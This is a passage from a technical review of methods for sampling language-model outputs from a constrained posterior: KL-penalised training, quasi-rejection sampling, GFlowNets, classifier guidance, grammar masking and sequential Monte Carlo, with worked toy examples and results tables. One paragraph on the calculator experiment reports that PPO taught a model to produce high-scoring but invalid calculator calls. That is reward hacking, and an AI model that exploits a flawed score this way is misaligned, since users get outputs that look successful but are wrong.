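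I think this reply answers only half of the objection. The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, but its scale matters. If we double the toy rewards and leave β alone, the potentials are 81 and 1, and 97% of forecasts end in "today" instead of 76%. Both targets are valid posteriors, but for different strengths of evidence. The rewards don't determine which strength is right, so whoever sets β has to choose it, whereas a calibrated classifier's strength is estimated from data.

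### Which direction of the KL divergence?

Khalifa and colleagues minimise KL(P‖π), where P is the posterior and π is the network's distribution, while reinforcement learning with a penalty minimises KL(π‖P). Both divergences are zero when π equals P, so the choice between them matters only if the network can't match P exactly.

KL(P‖π) averages over strings drawn from the posterior. It becomes very large if the network almost never generates a string that the posterior includes, and infinite if the network can't generate it at all. KL(π‖P) averages over strings drawn from the network. It penalises text that has zero probability under the posterior, but a string that the network never generates adds nothing to it, so the network can omit part of the posterior with only a modest increase in KL(π‖P).

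Suppose the toy network is too small to make the second word depend on the first. It can only learn one probability for "Rain" and one for "today". These are the best such networks for the soft posterior, with the effective sample size (ESS) that each would give as a proposal:

| Distribution | Rain today | Rain tomorrow | Sun today | Sun tomorrow | ESS per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft posterior | 23% | 23% | 53% | 1% | 1 |
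| Lowest KL(π‖P) | 34% | 2% | 60% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Lowest KL(P‖π) | 36% | 11% | 40% | 13% | 0.75 |
| Language model | 8% | 72% | 18% | 2% | 0.44 |

The posterior often produces "Rain tomorrow" and hardly ever "Sun tomorrow", but this network can't produce the first without sometimes producing the second. Minimising KL(π‖P) nearly eliminates "Rain tomorrow". Minimising KL(P‖π) keeps about half of its probability, but the network then produces "Sun tomorrow" twenty times too often.

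If we publish the network's output as it is, we may well prefer the first kind of error. The network with the lowest KL(π‖P) is a poor proposal, though. It writes "Rain tomorrow" once in 48 draws, each time with eleven times the average weight, and its effective sample size is lower than that of the language model we started from. The other network only wastes some draws, because its surplus forecasts get small weights.

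Larger experiments show the same pattern. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models with a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty, starting from eight random base models. The share of valid outputs approached 100%, but output variety fell towards zero and KL(P‖π) increased. The bigram models with the lowest KL(P‖π) were much closer to the posterior, but on average only 43% of their outputs were valid.

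Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with training under a KL penalty, on the task of generating text that a classifier would classify as "very positive". Of 10,000 outputs from the network trained with the KL penalty, 4,418 were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, and 3,560 were a second sentence. Each sample they show from their own method occurred once.

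*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum of a KL-penalised objective gives positive probability to everything the original model could produce. The paper concludes that the model can't collapse, but the proof covers only the optimum over all distributions, not the best distribution that a limited network can represent or the one where training stops. Positive probability is also a weak guarantee, since a string with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will almost never be sampled.

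Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. Under idealised training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to their difference in reward, so even a slightly better outcome ends up with nearly all the probability. This happens because training reinforces an outcome each time it occurs, so common outcomes get reinforced more often. To correct this, they divide the reward by the outcome's probability. Parshakova and colleagues' update also divides by this probability, since it is proportional to p(y)φ(y)/Q(y), whereas the ordinary reinforcement learning update is proportional to the reward.

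Researchers still minimise KL(π‖P) because they can estimate it from the network's own outputs, which are easy to draw. Minimising KL(P‖π) requires importance weights during training, and these are noisy when the proposal is far from the posterior. Parshakova and colleagues found that their method had difficulty converging when the constantly changing network served as its own proposal, so they update the proposal only occasionally.

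### Quasi-rejection sampling

A trained network that doesn't match the posterior exactly can still be a good proposal distribution for sampling from it. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) draw strings from such a network and keep each string y with probability min(1, w(y)/c), where w(y) is its importance weight and c is a constant the user chooses.

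If no weight exceeds c, this is ordinary rejection sampling, which is exact. For a neural proposal we rarely know the largest weight, and there may not be one. *Quasi-rejection sampling* allows any c. Strings with weights above c are then sampled too rarely, and the total variation distance from the posterior is at most the posterior probability of those strings.

Draws from the toy proposal that always writes "today" have weights of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for sun. With c = 0.9, we keep 29% of draws, and 69% of those are for sun, which is the correct share. With c = 0.3, we keep 47%, but only 43% of those are for sun. With c = 0.1, we keep every draw, and 20% are for sun, as in the proposal.

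Eikema and colleagues applied this to the network that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to write biographies of scientists, half of them women. By their measurements, 69.0% of its outputs were about scientists and 27.3% were about women.

| Share of draws kept | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

The original language model wrote biographies of female scientists 0.14% of the time. Training accounted for much of the increase from that rate, and rejection, at ten draws per output, accounted for most of the rest.

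Eikema and colleagues use importance sampling with the same proposal to estimate the remaining distance from the posterior. MCMC usually provides no such estimate. But like other checks that use only the proposal's own draws, this one can't detect false zeros, which are outputs that the posterior allows but the proposal gives zero probability.

### GFlowNets

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained language models with another objective, taken from *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets. The aim is for the network to write each string with probability proportional to a score R(y), here p(y)φ(y). Suppose x is an unfinished string that could also stop where it is, and t is a possible next token. If the network has reached its aim, then

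R(x) · π(t | x) · π(EOS | xt) = R(xt) · π(EOS | x)

because the probabilities of writing exactly xt and exactly x must be in the ratio R(xt) to R(x). The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over pairs of stopping points in a string. Z doesn't appear in it, and the training strings can come from any distribution with full support, without importance weights.

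Hu and colleagues first asked a 6-billion-parameter model for random whole numbers up to 100. The KL divergence of its outputs from the uniform distribution was 3.37 before training with their method and about 0.0001 afterwards. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, taught the model to write valid numbers, but the model still produced some much more often than others. Every valid number earned the same reward, so a more even distribution would not have increased the reward.

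They then trained the same model to do sums with a simple calculator, using 50 worked examples and 1,000 sums with only the answers. On new sums with three numbers it got 95.2% right, against 72.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and 30.6% after PPO. On sums with five numbers, longer than any in training, it got 40.7% right, against 12.8% and 5.6%. After PPO, the model produced strings that scored highly but weren't valid calls to the calculator. The score was a poor guide to good reasoning, and a network that spreads its outputs over the whole posterior depends less on the few strings where the score is most wrong.

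### GrammarRL, and when training is worth it

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, September 2026) directly compared training with sampling. Outputs had to follow a grammar, which local masking enforced during both training and use. The reward had two parts, both computed with the frozen original model: how probable the output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output. The second part discourages vague answers, which are often probable given the input. With the first part alone, a 1-billion-parameter model left blank 24% of the fields that should have contained a name.

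They tested this model on turning English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), sorting scientific abstracts by field, and extracting names. The sampling methods used ten particles and the untrained model. They gave no score on the abstracts for sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights unfinished strings and drops weak ones. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Cost per output | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
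|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most probable token each time | 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Importance sampling | 10 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 0.24 | – | 0.58 |
| GrammarRL | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

GrammarRL scored clearly higher on glosses, tied on names and scored lower than importance sampling on abstracts, with a tenth of the compute for generation. These scores measure agreement with reference answers, not closeness to the posterior. When generating, GrammarRL takes the most probable allowed token at each step instead of sampling. The methods also had different targets, because importance sampling used the probability of the input given the output as its potential, while sequential Monte Carlo used hand-written checks. On glosses, importance sampling did worse than plain masking. This could be because ten particles were too few or because the posterior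 was a bad target for the task, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Training took roughly 5 to 18 hours on one H100 processor. If a single pass takes one second on the same machine, GrammarRL saves nine seconds per output compared with ten particles, and it recovers the training time after 2,000 to 7,200 outputs. Training is therefore worthwhile for someone who extracts names from a million documents, but not for someone who needs fifty outputs and then a different format, because each new grammar requires another training run. Sampling needs no training run, so we can change the requirement from one output to the next.

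Cohen and colleagues train with much less compute by leaving the network unchanged and learning one number per vocabulary token, which they add to that token's score at every step. In the toy example, adding ln 0.1 to the score of "Rain" and ln 0.9 to that of "Sun", and forbidding "tomorrow", gives the exact hard posterior because each word can occur in only one position. In ordinary text, the right correction for a word depends on what came before, and a fixed number can capture only the part that is the same in every context.

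Tuccio and colleagues suggest combining training with sampling by using their trained network as a proposal, which would reduce the number of samples needed, but they haven't tested this. Since they trained it by reinforcement learning, it may have dropped parts of the posterior, like the toy network with an effective sample size of 0.31 per draw. If half of the draws come from that toy network and half from the original language model, the effective sample size is about 0.9 per draw, roughly double what the better of the two achieves alone. The mixture does better because it includes both the sunny forecasts that the language model rarely writes and "Rain tomorrow", which the toy network dropped.

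## Correcting token-by-token control with weights, 2021 to 2026

We can leave the language model unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities during generation, which avoids training a new network for each requirement. To sample exactly from the posterior, we multiply each next-token probability by ψ*, the average of φ over the model's completions after that token, and rescale. ψ* is generally intractable, so practical methods replace it with a tractable *shaping function* ψ. The samples then no longer follow the posterior, but importance weights can correct for the difference.

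### Guiding each token with a classifier

Suppose the requirement is an attribute a, such as a formal tone, and φ(y) is the probability that string y has it. For an unfinished string x, ψ*(x) is then P(a | x), the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. In this notation, the exact rule is Bayes' rule for the next token t:

P(t | x, a) = p(t | x) · P(a | xt) / P(a | x)

The language model provides p(t | x), and rescaling takes care of the denominator, which leaves only P(a | xt) to find.

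In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) estimated this factor with a small classifier. They labelled each training text by whether it had the attribute, then trained the classifier on every prefix of that text with the same label. The classifier therefore learns to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the attribute, whereas earlier methods scored only the words so far.

In one test, the method had to complete the final couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first line of each. A program checked the new line for iambic pentameter, a rhyme and the end of a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. One of its lines had to rhyme with "fear" and ended "That's pretty clear". The word "clear" could have come two syllables earlier, but "pretty" moved it to the tenth syllable, where the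 rhyme belonged. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, mostly because the checker was narrow.)

Guided sampling draws token t with probability proportional to p(t | x)ψ(xt). This gives the posterior only if ψ equals ψ* up to a factor that is the same for every token that could follow x. Suppose the toy forecasts must end in "today", and a classifier gives "Rain" 0.2 and "Sun" 0.8 when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. "Rain" then scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and "Sun" scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so "Rain" opens 50% of forecasts instead of 31%.

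FUDGE has other sources of error. It considers only the 200 most probable next tokens, which can cause false zeros. For the couplets, it multiplied the outputs of three classifiers as if metre, rhyme and sentence endings were independent. The training texts also matter because ψ* is an average over the model's own completions, and a classifier trained on human writing would estimate a different average. Yang and Klein trained their couplet classifiers on ten million samples from GPT-2 Medium itself.

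An ordinary classifier has to evaluate each candidate token separately, which is slow for a large vocabulary. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a small language model that can write in a wanted or an unwanted style. One pass in each style gives the probability of every next token, and Bayes' rule turns each token's two probabilities into the probability of the wanted style. Guiding GPT-2 XL this way took 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 without guidance. Comparing the two styles also cancels whatever they share. The small model had learned from film reviews and, on its own, tended to turn any prompt into one, but when used as a guide it changed the tone of passages from books while they still read like books.

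To steer more strongly, Krause and colleagues raised the probability of the wanted style to a power greater than 1 and discarded tokens for which that probability was low. They describe both steps as heuristics. With a power of 2 and a perfect classifier, "Rain" would open 5% of the toy forecasts instead of 31%. Some users may prefer that, but the resulting distribution isn't the posterior. Yang and Klein mention a similar adjustment but decided against it for this reason.

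### Masking and its bias

Local masking is guidance with a crude shaping function ψ(x), which is 1 if any valid string begins with x and 0 otherwise. It gives the same value to a beginning that the model almost always completes validly and one that it almost never does. Both first words of the toy forecast can lead to "today", so both get a 1, and masking produces "Rain today" 80% of the time instead of 31%.

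Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this distortion in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a mask that allowed only 00000 and all five-bit strings beginning with 1, and the share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%.

The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and the mask allowed both. After a 0, however, the only valid string was 00000. In the paper's illustration, 00000 has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for 11111. Sampling from the posterior would therefore almost never produce 00000, but masking produces it whenever the first bit is 0.

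The same thing happens in code when the model starts to answer in English. In an example from Loula and colleagues, the model's explanation of a Python function would begin with "if you have a list". The mask allows "if" because it is also valid Python. The model then has to continue with something like "if tensors in torch.tensor", which is valid Python but doesn't answer the question.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns ψ* from its own outputs. It generates the first output by ordinary masking, then works backwards along the string, lowering ψ to account for the probability of the forbidden tokens. If the first toy output is "Rain today", ASAp lowers ψ("Rain") from 1 to 0.1, because the forbidden "tomorrow" had 90% of the probability after "Rain". "Rain" now opens 0.08/0.28, or 29%, of forecasts. After the first "Sun today", ψ("Sun") falls to 0.9 and sampling is exact.

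This can take a long time on real problems. Park and colleagues used Mistral 7B to draw 2,000 programs for each of 30 problems. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, it produced 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for masking. On another where it converged slowly, it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking, which happened to favour the most likely answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that convergence is slow because the algorithm has to encounter each error before correcting for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length.

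### The missing weight

We can correct masked samples without learning ψ*. Let A(x) be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows after x. Masking rescales by dividing by A(x), so Q(t | x) = p(t | x)/A(x) for each allowed token. Multiplying over a whole string y = y₁y₂…y_N gives

p(y)/Q(y) = A(empty string) · A(y₁) · A(y₁y₂) · … · A(y₁…y_N)

For a valid string, φ(y) is 1, so this product is the importance weight. In the toy example, it is 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for sun, as we found earlier for the proposal that always writes "today". A masking program already computes A(x), so it only has to keep the factors to get the weights, with no extra calls to the model.

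*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* describes these factors as a form of hindsight. Masking selects a token without accounting for how hard it will be to continue, and the weight then penalises the string if continuing was hard.

Weights also correct classifier guidance. With the classifier that gave 0.2 and 0.8, guided sampling produces each valid forecast half the time. The weights are 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 for rain and 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 for sun, and their average is Z = 0.26. Each draw adds 0.87 to the effective sample size, compared with 0.40 for masking, so even a rather inaccurate classifier can make a good proposal.

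### Sequential Monte Carlo

If we compute weights only for finished strings, we spend as much on a hopeless beginning as on a promising one. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) uses the weights while the strings are growing. It starts with M empty particles of weight 1 and repeats three steps until every particle has ended:

1. *Extend.* Draw a next token t for each unfinished particle x from the proposal Q(t | x).
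2. *Reweight.* Multiply the particle's weight by p(t | x)/Q(t | x) and by ψ(xt)/ψ(x). For the empty string, ψ is 1. When a string ends, φ(y) takes the place of ψ(xt).
3. *Resample.* If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, draw M particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Give each one the average of the old weights.

Suppose we run this on the toy forecasts with ten particles, masking as the proposal, and a poor shaping function that gives 0.05 to "Rain" and 0.8 to "Sun". A typical first step produces eight particles with "Rain" and two with "Sun". Their weights are 0.05 and 0.8 respectively, so the effective sample size is 2² / (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.64), or about 3.1. If the threshold is a third of M, we resample. The "Rain" particles have a combined weight of 0.4 out of 2, so on average we keep two copies with "Rain" and eight with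 "Sun", each with a weight of 0.2.

All ten particles then add "today". The factor for rain is 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the factor for sun is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The final weights are 0.4 for each rain forecast and 0.225 for each sunny one. The ten weights add up to 2.6, so Ẑ = 0.26, and the sunny forecasts have 1.8/2.6, or 69%, of the weight. Ẑ and the 69% share are both correct even though the shaping function was wrong by a factor of two for rain.

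This works because the shaping terms cancel. Without resampling, the final weight of a three-token string abc, writing the step for EOS as part of the last factor, is

[p(y)/Q(y)] · [ψ(a)/1] · [ψ(ab)/ψ(a)] · [φ(y)/ψ(ab)] = p(y)φ(y)/Q(y)

Each ψ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. Resampling preserves this cancellation on average, because it replaces a heavy particle with several lighter ones of the same expected total weight. In the example, two sunny particles of weight 0.8 became eight of weight 0.2. The shaping function therefore changes which beginnings we copy, but not the distribution we approach as M grows. If we never resample and the proposal doesn't depend on ψ, then ψ has no effect.

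Resampling helps most with long strings. For the bulletin of ten independent toy forecasts, all of which must end in "today", importance sampling with masking and 100 particles estimates Z with a standard error of about ten times Z. Resampling after each forecast reduces the standard error to about 40% of Z. For 20 forecasts, the standard error is about 1,000 times Z without resampling and 59% of Z with it. The error grows more slowly with resampling because the forecasts' weights no longer multiply across the whole bulletin.

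Statisticians developed SMC for other problems, and by 2011 language researchers had used it for tasks such as finding word boundaries. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied it to LLaMA models in 2023, in the paper that describes the weights as hindsight. In one example, the model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masking got stuck after "mortg" and "infl" because the mask allowed these fragments but not the rest of either word. SMC produced complete sentences, including one that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

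Lew and colleagues also contrast SMC with *beam search*, which keeps several unfinished strings too but looks for the most probable completion. With a large beam, beam search completed the prompt with the single word "no". The model gives this answer a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but each individual long answer is even less likely. More computation makes beam search better at finding such answers but brings SMC closer to the posterior.

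### When an unfinished string may get zero

The cancellation fails if ψ gives zero to a beginning that could still lead to an allowed string, because resampling drops every particle with that beginning before a later factor can correct its weight. A shaping function is *admissible* if ψ(x) is positive whenever ψ*(x) is positive. This is the support condition for unfinished strings. If the toy shaping function gave zero to "Sun", no sunny forecast would survive, and Ẑ would converge to 0.08 as we added particles, even with a proposal that has full support.

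Loula and colleagues ensure this by assuming that a potential that gives zero to an unfinished string also gives zero to every string that begins with it. The programmer who writes a potential must make sure it meets this condition. Half a line of Python is usually a syntax error, so a potential that ran the unfinished code would reject almost every correct program while the model was still writing it. Loula and colleagues' potential for Python runs only the complete statements.

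Estimating ψ* from a few sampled completions can cause the same problem. If we sample three second words after "Rain", all three are "tomorrow" 73% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. We can prevent this by adding a small positive number to ψ. If ψ is positive but much too small, we will probably still drop the particle, but using more particles fixes this.

### Too many copies

Resampling also reduces variety. In the toy run, the final effective sample size is 9.3 out of 10, but eight of the ten particles descend from two draws of "Sun". The effective sample size counts copies as separate draws, so it overstates how much we know. In a long text, repeated resampling can leave every particle with the same opening sentences. Even when all the weights are equal, drawing with replacement drops about 37% of a large set of particles, which is a good reason to resample only when the weights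 are uneven.

Lew and colleagues extend each unfinished particle in several ways, then choose M different strings from the larger set and adjust the weights so that the estimate of Z remains unbiased. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the last part of some copies. They accept or reject each new version with a Metropolis–Hastings step that uses sampled completions to estimate ψ*. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

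But that score doesn't show that the samples follow a posterior. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use different target distributions for the particles and the rewriting step, and they rewrite only copies with a low reward. The usual proof that SMC converges to its target requires the rewriting step to leave that target unchanged, so it doesn't cover this combination.

### Learning the shaping function

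A simple rule for ψ may give no useful signal until the last few words, for example when a story needs a particular kind of ending. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to compute ψ, which they call a *twist function*. Training raises ψ for the beginnings of posterior samples and lowers it for beginnings that are likely under the current ψ. When no exact posterior samples are available, weighted particles replace them. Training minimises a KL divergence in the direction that penalises missing parts of the posterior, which should make resampling less likely to discard good beginnings.

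Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. They targeted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the story model generally found none. SMC with the learned ψ found them and, with enough particles, estimated Z accurately. When they also used ψ to choose each token, they needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no difference, because the proposal already contained the information in ψ.

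They also compared several training methods on three tasks. The table gives KL(P‖Q) for the resulting proposals. It includes FUDGE's method for training ψ and two methods that train the proposal directly: the one Parshakova and colleagues introduced, and PPO.

| Training method | Toxic stories | Reviews with a set sentiment | Filling gaps in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' ψ | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
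| FUDGE's ψ | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Parshakova and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) draws. For toxic stories, that is about 3 draws with the new ψ and 7 with FUDGE's. For filling gaps, it is about 7,000 with the new ψ and 400 million with FUDGE's. The directly trained proposal needs only 130 for filling gaps, so a learned shaping function isn't always the better choice.

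To measure these divergences, Zhao and colleagues needed log Z, which they bounded from both sides. The average of log Ẑ over many runs is too low, because the logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equally large overestimate. They got an average that is too high by putting one exact posterior sample among the particles and keeping it through every resampling step.

In the toy example, Z is 0.26. With masking and a single particle, the two averages correspond to estimates of 0.16 and 0.46 for Z. With ten particles and no resampling, they correspond to 0.24 and 0.28. The gap between the two averages also limits how far the sampler's output can be from the posterior, because the KL divergences in the two directions add up to no more than the gap. With ten particles, the gap is about 0.16.

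The upper bound can also reveal a false zero, which the lower bound can't. If the proposal can't produce the posterior sample, Q(y) is zero and the weight is infinite. But that sample can be hard to get. If the attribute can take many values, we can draw a string from the model, then draw its attribute from φ, and use the string as an exact posterior sample for whichever value came up. If we need one particular rare value, we may have to use rejection sampling.

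### Four tasks, seven methods

Loula and colleagues measured what each part of SMC contributes in practice. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for three tasks and 70 billion for data science. Each task except data science had a grammar, which they enforced by masking, and all four had a slower check that was too expensive to run on every possible next token:

- For *goal inference*, the model translated a description of a goal for stacking blocks into a formal planning language. The check simulated a correct plan and tested whether it reached the stated goal.
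- For *molecules*, the model wrote new molecules in a chemical notation. The check tested whether the unfinished molecule was chemically valid, and the score was a standard measure of how drug-like the result was.
- For *data science*, the model wrote Python code. The check ran the complete statements on a test case and looked for errors.
- For *SQL*, the model turned questions into database queries. The check tested whether each column belonged to the tables in the query.

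The particle methods used ten particles. The scores are averages weighted by each particle's share, so they estimate how good a single output would be. "Weights" in the table means the correction for masking.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
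| Masking, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking and check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, weights and check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All of these | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

(With no grammar for data science, there was no masking to correct, and its last two rows show the check without and with resampling.)

Without the check, the weights raised the scores for molecules and SQL by about 0.04 and made no significant difference to goal inference. With the check, they helped only on SQL. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that masking may distort code and formal notation less than it distorts ordinary prose.

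The check made a much larger difference to goal inference and molecules. Part of this difference comes from the new information the check provides, rather than from better sampling. For example, the check runs the code to find out whether it crashes, which a language model can only predict.

Adding resampling to the weights and the check raised the score by 0.16 for goal inference, 0.17 for molecules and 0.06 for data science, and left SQL unchanged. The gain for goal inference was larger without the check, where resampling raised the score from 0.083 to 0.401. The target distribution is the same with and without resampling, so the difference comes from how the ten particles approximate it. Once resampling was in use, adding the simulator raised the score by only 0.018, well within the uncertainty.

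On molecules, data science and SQL, SMC did at least as well as importance sampling did with ten times as many particles. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. With all the components combined, the small models beat models more than eight times their size on every task except SQL.

### Does a closer approximation give better answers?

Loula and colleagues argue that these gains come from getting closer to the posterior. They estimated KL(Q‖P) for the output of each method that used the check, up to a constant shared by all methods on a given problem. On all four tasks, the methods with weights were significantly closer to the posterior than the one without. Resampling brought the output significantly closer for goal inference and data science, where it also raised the scores. On SQL, it neither raised the scores nor significantly changed the estimated KL(Q‖P).

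The score and closeness to the posterior didn't always improve together, however. On the molecule task, resampling produced the largest gain in score but no significant change in closeness. On goal inference, the weights brought the output closer to the posterior without improving the score. The comparison also used only one problem from each task, chosen for its typical accuracy, so it can't show how often the two improve together.

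The paper's other evidence is that particles with more weight tended to have better scores. For goal inference, the correlation was 0.14 with masking and weights, 0.68 after adding the check, and 0.79 after also adding resampling. But a check that tests the stated goal against a correct plan will give more weight to correct answers almost by design. The evidence convinces me that better inference helps when the potential is a good guide to correctness, as it was here, but it doesn't show that the posterior is the right target when the potential is poor.

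### How accurate does the shaping function have to be?

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, proved how the cost of sampling depends on ψ. They consider texts of T steps, where a step can be a token or a sentence, and make two assumptions about ψ:

- One step never raises or lowers ψ by more than a factor of L.
- For every unfinished string x, ψ(x) is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average of ψ one step later, taken over the model's own next steps.

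The exact ψ* has ε = 0, because it equals its own average one step later. Masking can be very far from this. In the toy example, it sets ψ("Rain") to 1, but the average after the next word is 0.1, a factor of 10 lower. The first assumption rules out hard constraints, since a value of zero would make the factor infinite. It allows the toy example's soft classifier, where the largest change in ψ* is from 0.82 for "Sun" to 0.1 for "Sun tomorrow", so L is 8.2.

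Zhu and Lu first prove a lower bound on the number of operations needed by any sampler that learns about the model only by drawing next steps from it, can evaluate ψ on any beginning, and outputs only strings it has drawn step by step. Under the first assumption alone, some problems require on the order of L^(2T/3) operations to come within 1/3 of the posterior in total variation distance. With L = 2 and T = 100, that is about 10²⁰. Under both assumptions, the bound is (1 + ε)^(2T/3), which is about 570 for ε = 0.1 and less than 2 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

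They then prove that SMC can take advantage of a good ψ. With the language model as the proposal, it gets within a distance δ of the posterior if the number of particles is at least

L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

For a fixed ε, this grows exponentially with T. But if ε is at most c/T for some constant c, the exponential factor never exceeds e^(6c) for any T. The number of particles then grows in proportion to T, and the total work in proportion to T².

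The guarantee still requires far more particles than people use in practice. For L = 2, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, it requires about 12 million particles when ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁹ when ε = 0.1. Loula and colleagues used ten. The formula gives a number that is always sufficient under the assumptions, but ordinary problems may need far fewer particles. The formula is more useful for showing how the required accuracy changes with length. A text ten times as long needs a ψ with about a tenth of the error at each step.

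This condition is hard to meet, because ε is the largest error over all beginnings, including those the model hardly ever writes. Nobody can check them all for a real language model. A learned ψ could be accurate on nearly every text it is applied to and still have a large ε.

Zhu and Lu also analyse a single draw guided by ψ without weights, as in FUDGE. The draw's distribution is at most 2Tε from the posterior, or 0.2 for 100 tokens and an ε of 0.001. Spending more computation on the same procedure doesn't reduce this error. Reducing it requires a better ψ, weighting several particles, or a Metropolis–Hastings step that accepts or rejects whole strings. With the Metropolis–Hastings step, under the same assumptions and with ε of order 1/T, the computation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ instead of in proportion to 1/δ, apart from a small chance of failure.

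## Choosing the proposal: experiments of 2025 and 2026

Any proposal that meets the support condition gives the right answer with enough particles. In practice people use between five and a few dozen, so the output depends heavily on which texts the proposal tends to produce.

We want a proposal Q that is close to the posterior P, fast to sample from, and able to produce every output that P includes. We can accept slower draws in exchange for a closer proposal. Importance sampling needs about exp(KL(P‖Q)) draws, so a proposal that takes ten times as long per draw still reduces the total time if it lowers the KL divergence by more than ln 10, or about 2.3. Over a sentence of 23 tokens, that is 0.1 per token. With resampling, the saving is smaller. If Q gives zero probability to an output that P includes, no number of draws will produce it.

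Most of the experiments below measured accuracy on a task and not KL divergence, so they show how close a proposal is only indirectly.

### Filling in a syntax tree

Xefteri and colleagues took 301 English sentences written by people, parsed them and deleted the words. Each remaining tree fixes the number of words (8.5 on average and at most 20), the part of speech of each word, and how the words group into phrases. The task is to write a new sentence with the same tree. To score an output, they parsed it and compared its phrases with the target's using F1, which runs from 0 (no phrases in common) to 100 (identical trees).

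GPT-4 did poorly at this when prompted. It wrote a sentence of the right length for only 42% of the trees, and its F1 was 47. Five worked examples raised F1 to 53. F1 was only 70 even when the prompt contained the original sentence and GPT-4 just had to copy it.

The likelihood φ(y) is the product of the probabilities that a neural tagger gives to the target tree's tags. The tagger encodes a tree as two tags for every word except the last, which gets one. A second tagger, which sees only the words so far, provides the shaping function ψ for unfinished sentences. It is a much weaker parser. The GPT-2 version has an F1 of 69, compared with 95 for the full tagger, which also sees the later words.

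The experiment compared two proposals. One is the language model itself. The other multiplies in a simple model q of which words fit which parts of speech:

Q(word | sentence so far) ∝ p(word | sentence so far) · q(word | its part of speech, the next word's part of speech)

To save time, the formula uses the language model's probability for only the first token of the word. Xefteri and colleagues estimated q from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text published in 1993. If the tree has an article followed by a noun, for example, q favours words like "the" and "a". The second proposal therefore uses the word classes in the tree, one word ahead, but no information about how the words group into phrases.

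They used 20 particles with the first proposal and 6 with the second. The table gives F1 scores. "One draw" means a single unweighted sentence from the proposal.

| Model | Proposal | One draw | Importance sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | Language model | 12.31 | 21.18 | 28.26 |
| GPT2-large | With parts of speech | 82.89 | 91.22 | 93.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, no prompt | Language model | 10.05 | 16.45 | 16.12 |
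| Llama 3 8B, no prompt | With parts of speech | 76.49 | 86.50 | 90.18 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | Language model | 29.41 | 56.42 | 58.18 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | With parts of speech | 86.38 | 91.58 | 92.78 |

For GPT2-large, F1 rose by 81 points from the worst result to the best. Changing the proposal accounts for 71 of those points, even with fewer particles, and weighting and resampling account for the other 11 (the figures are rounded).

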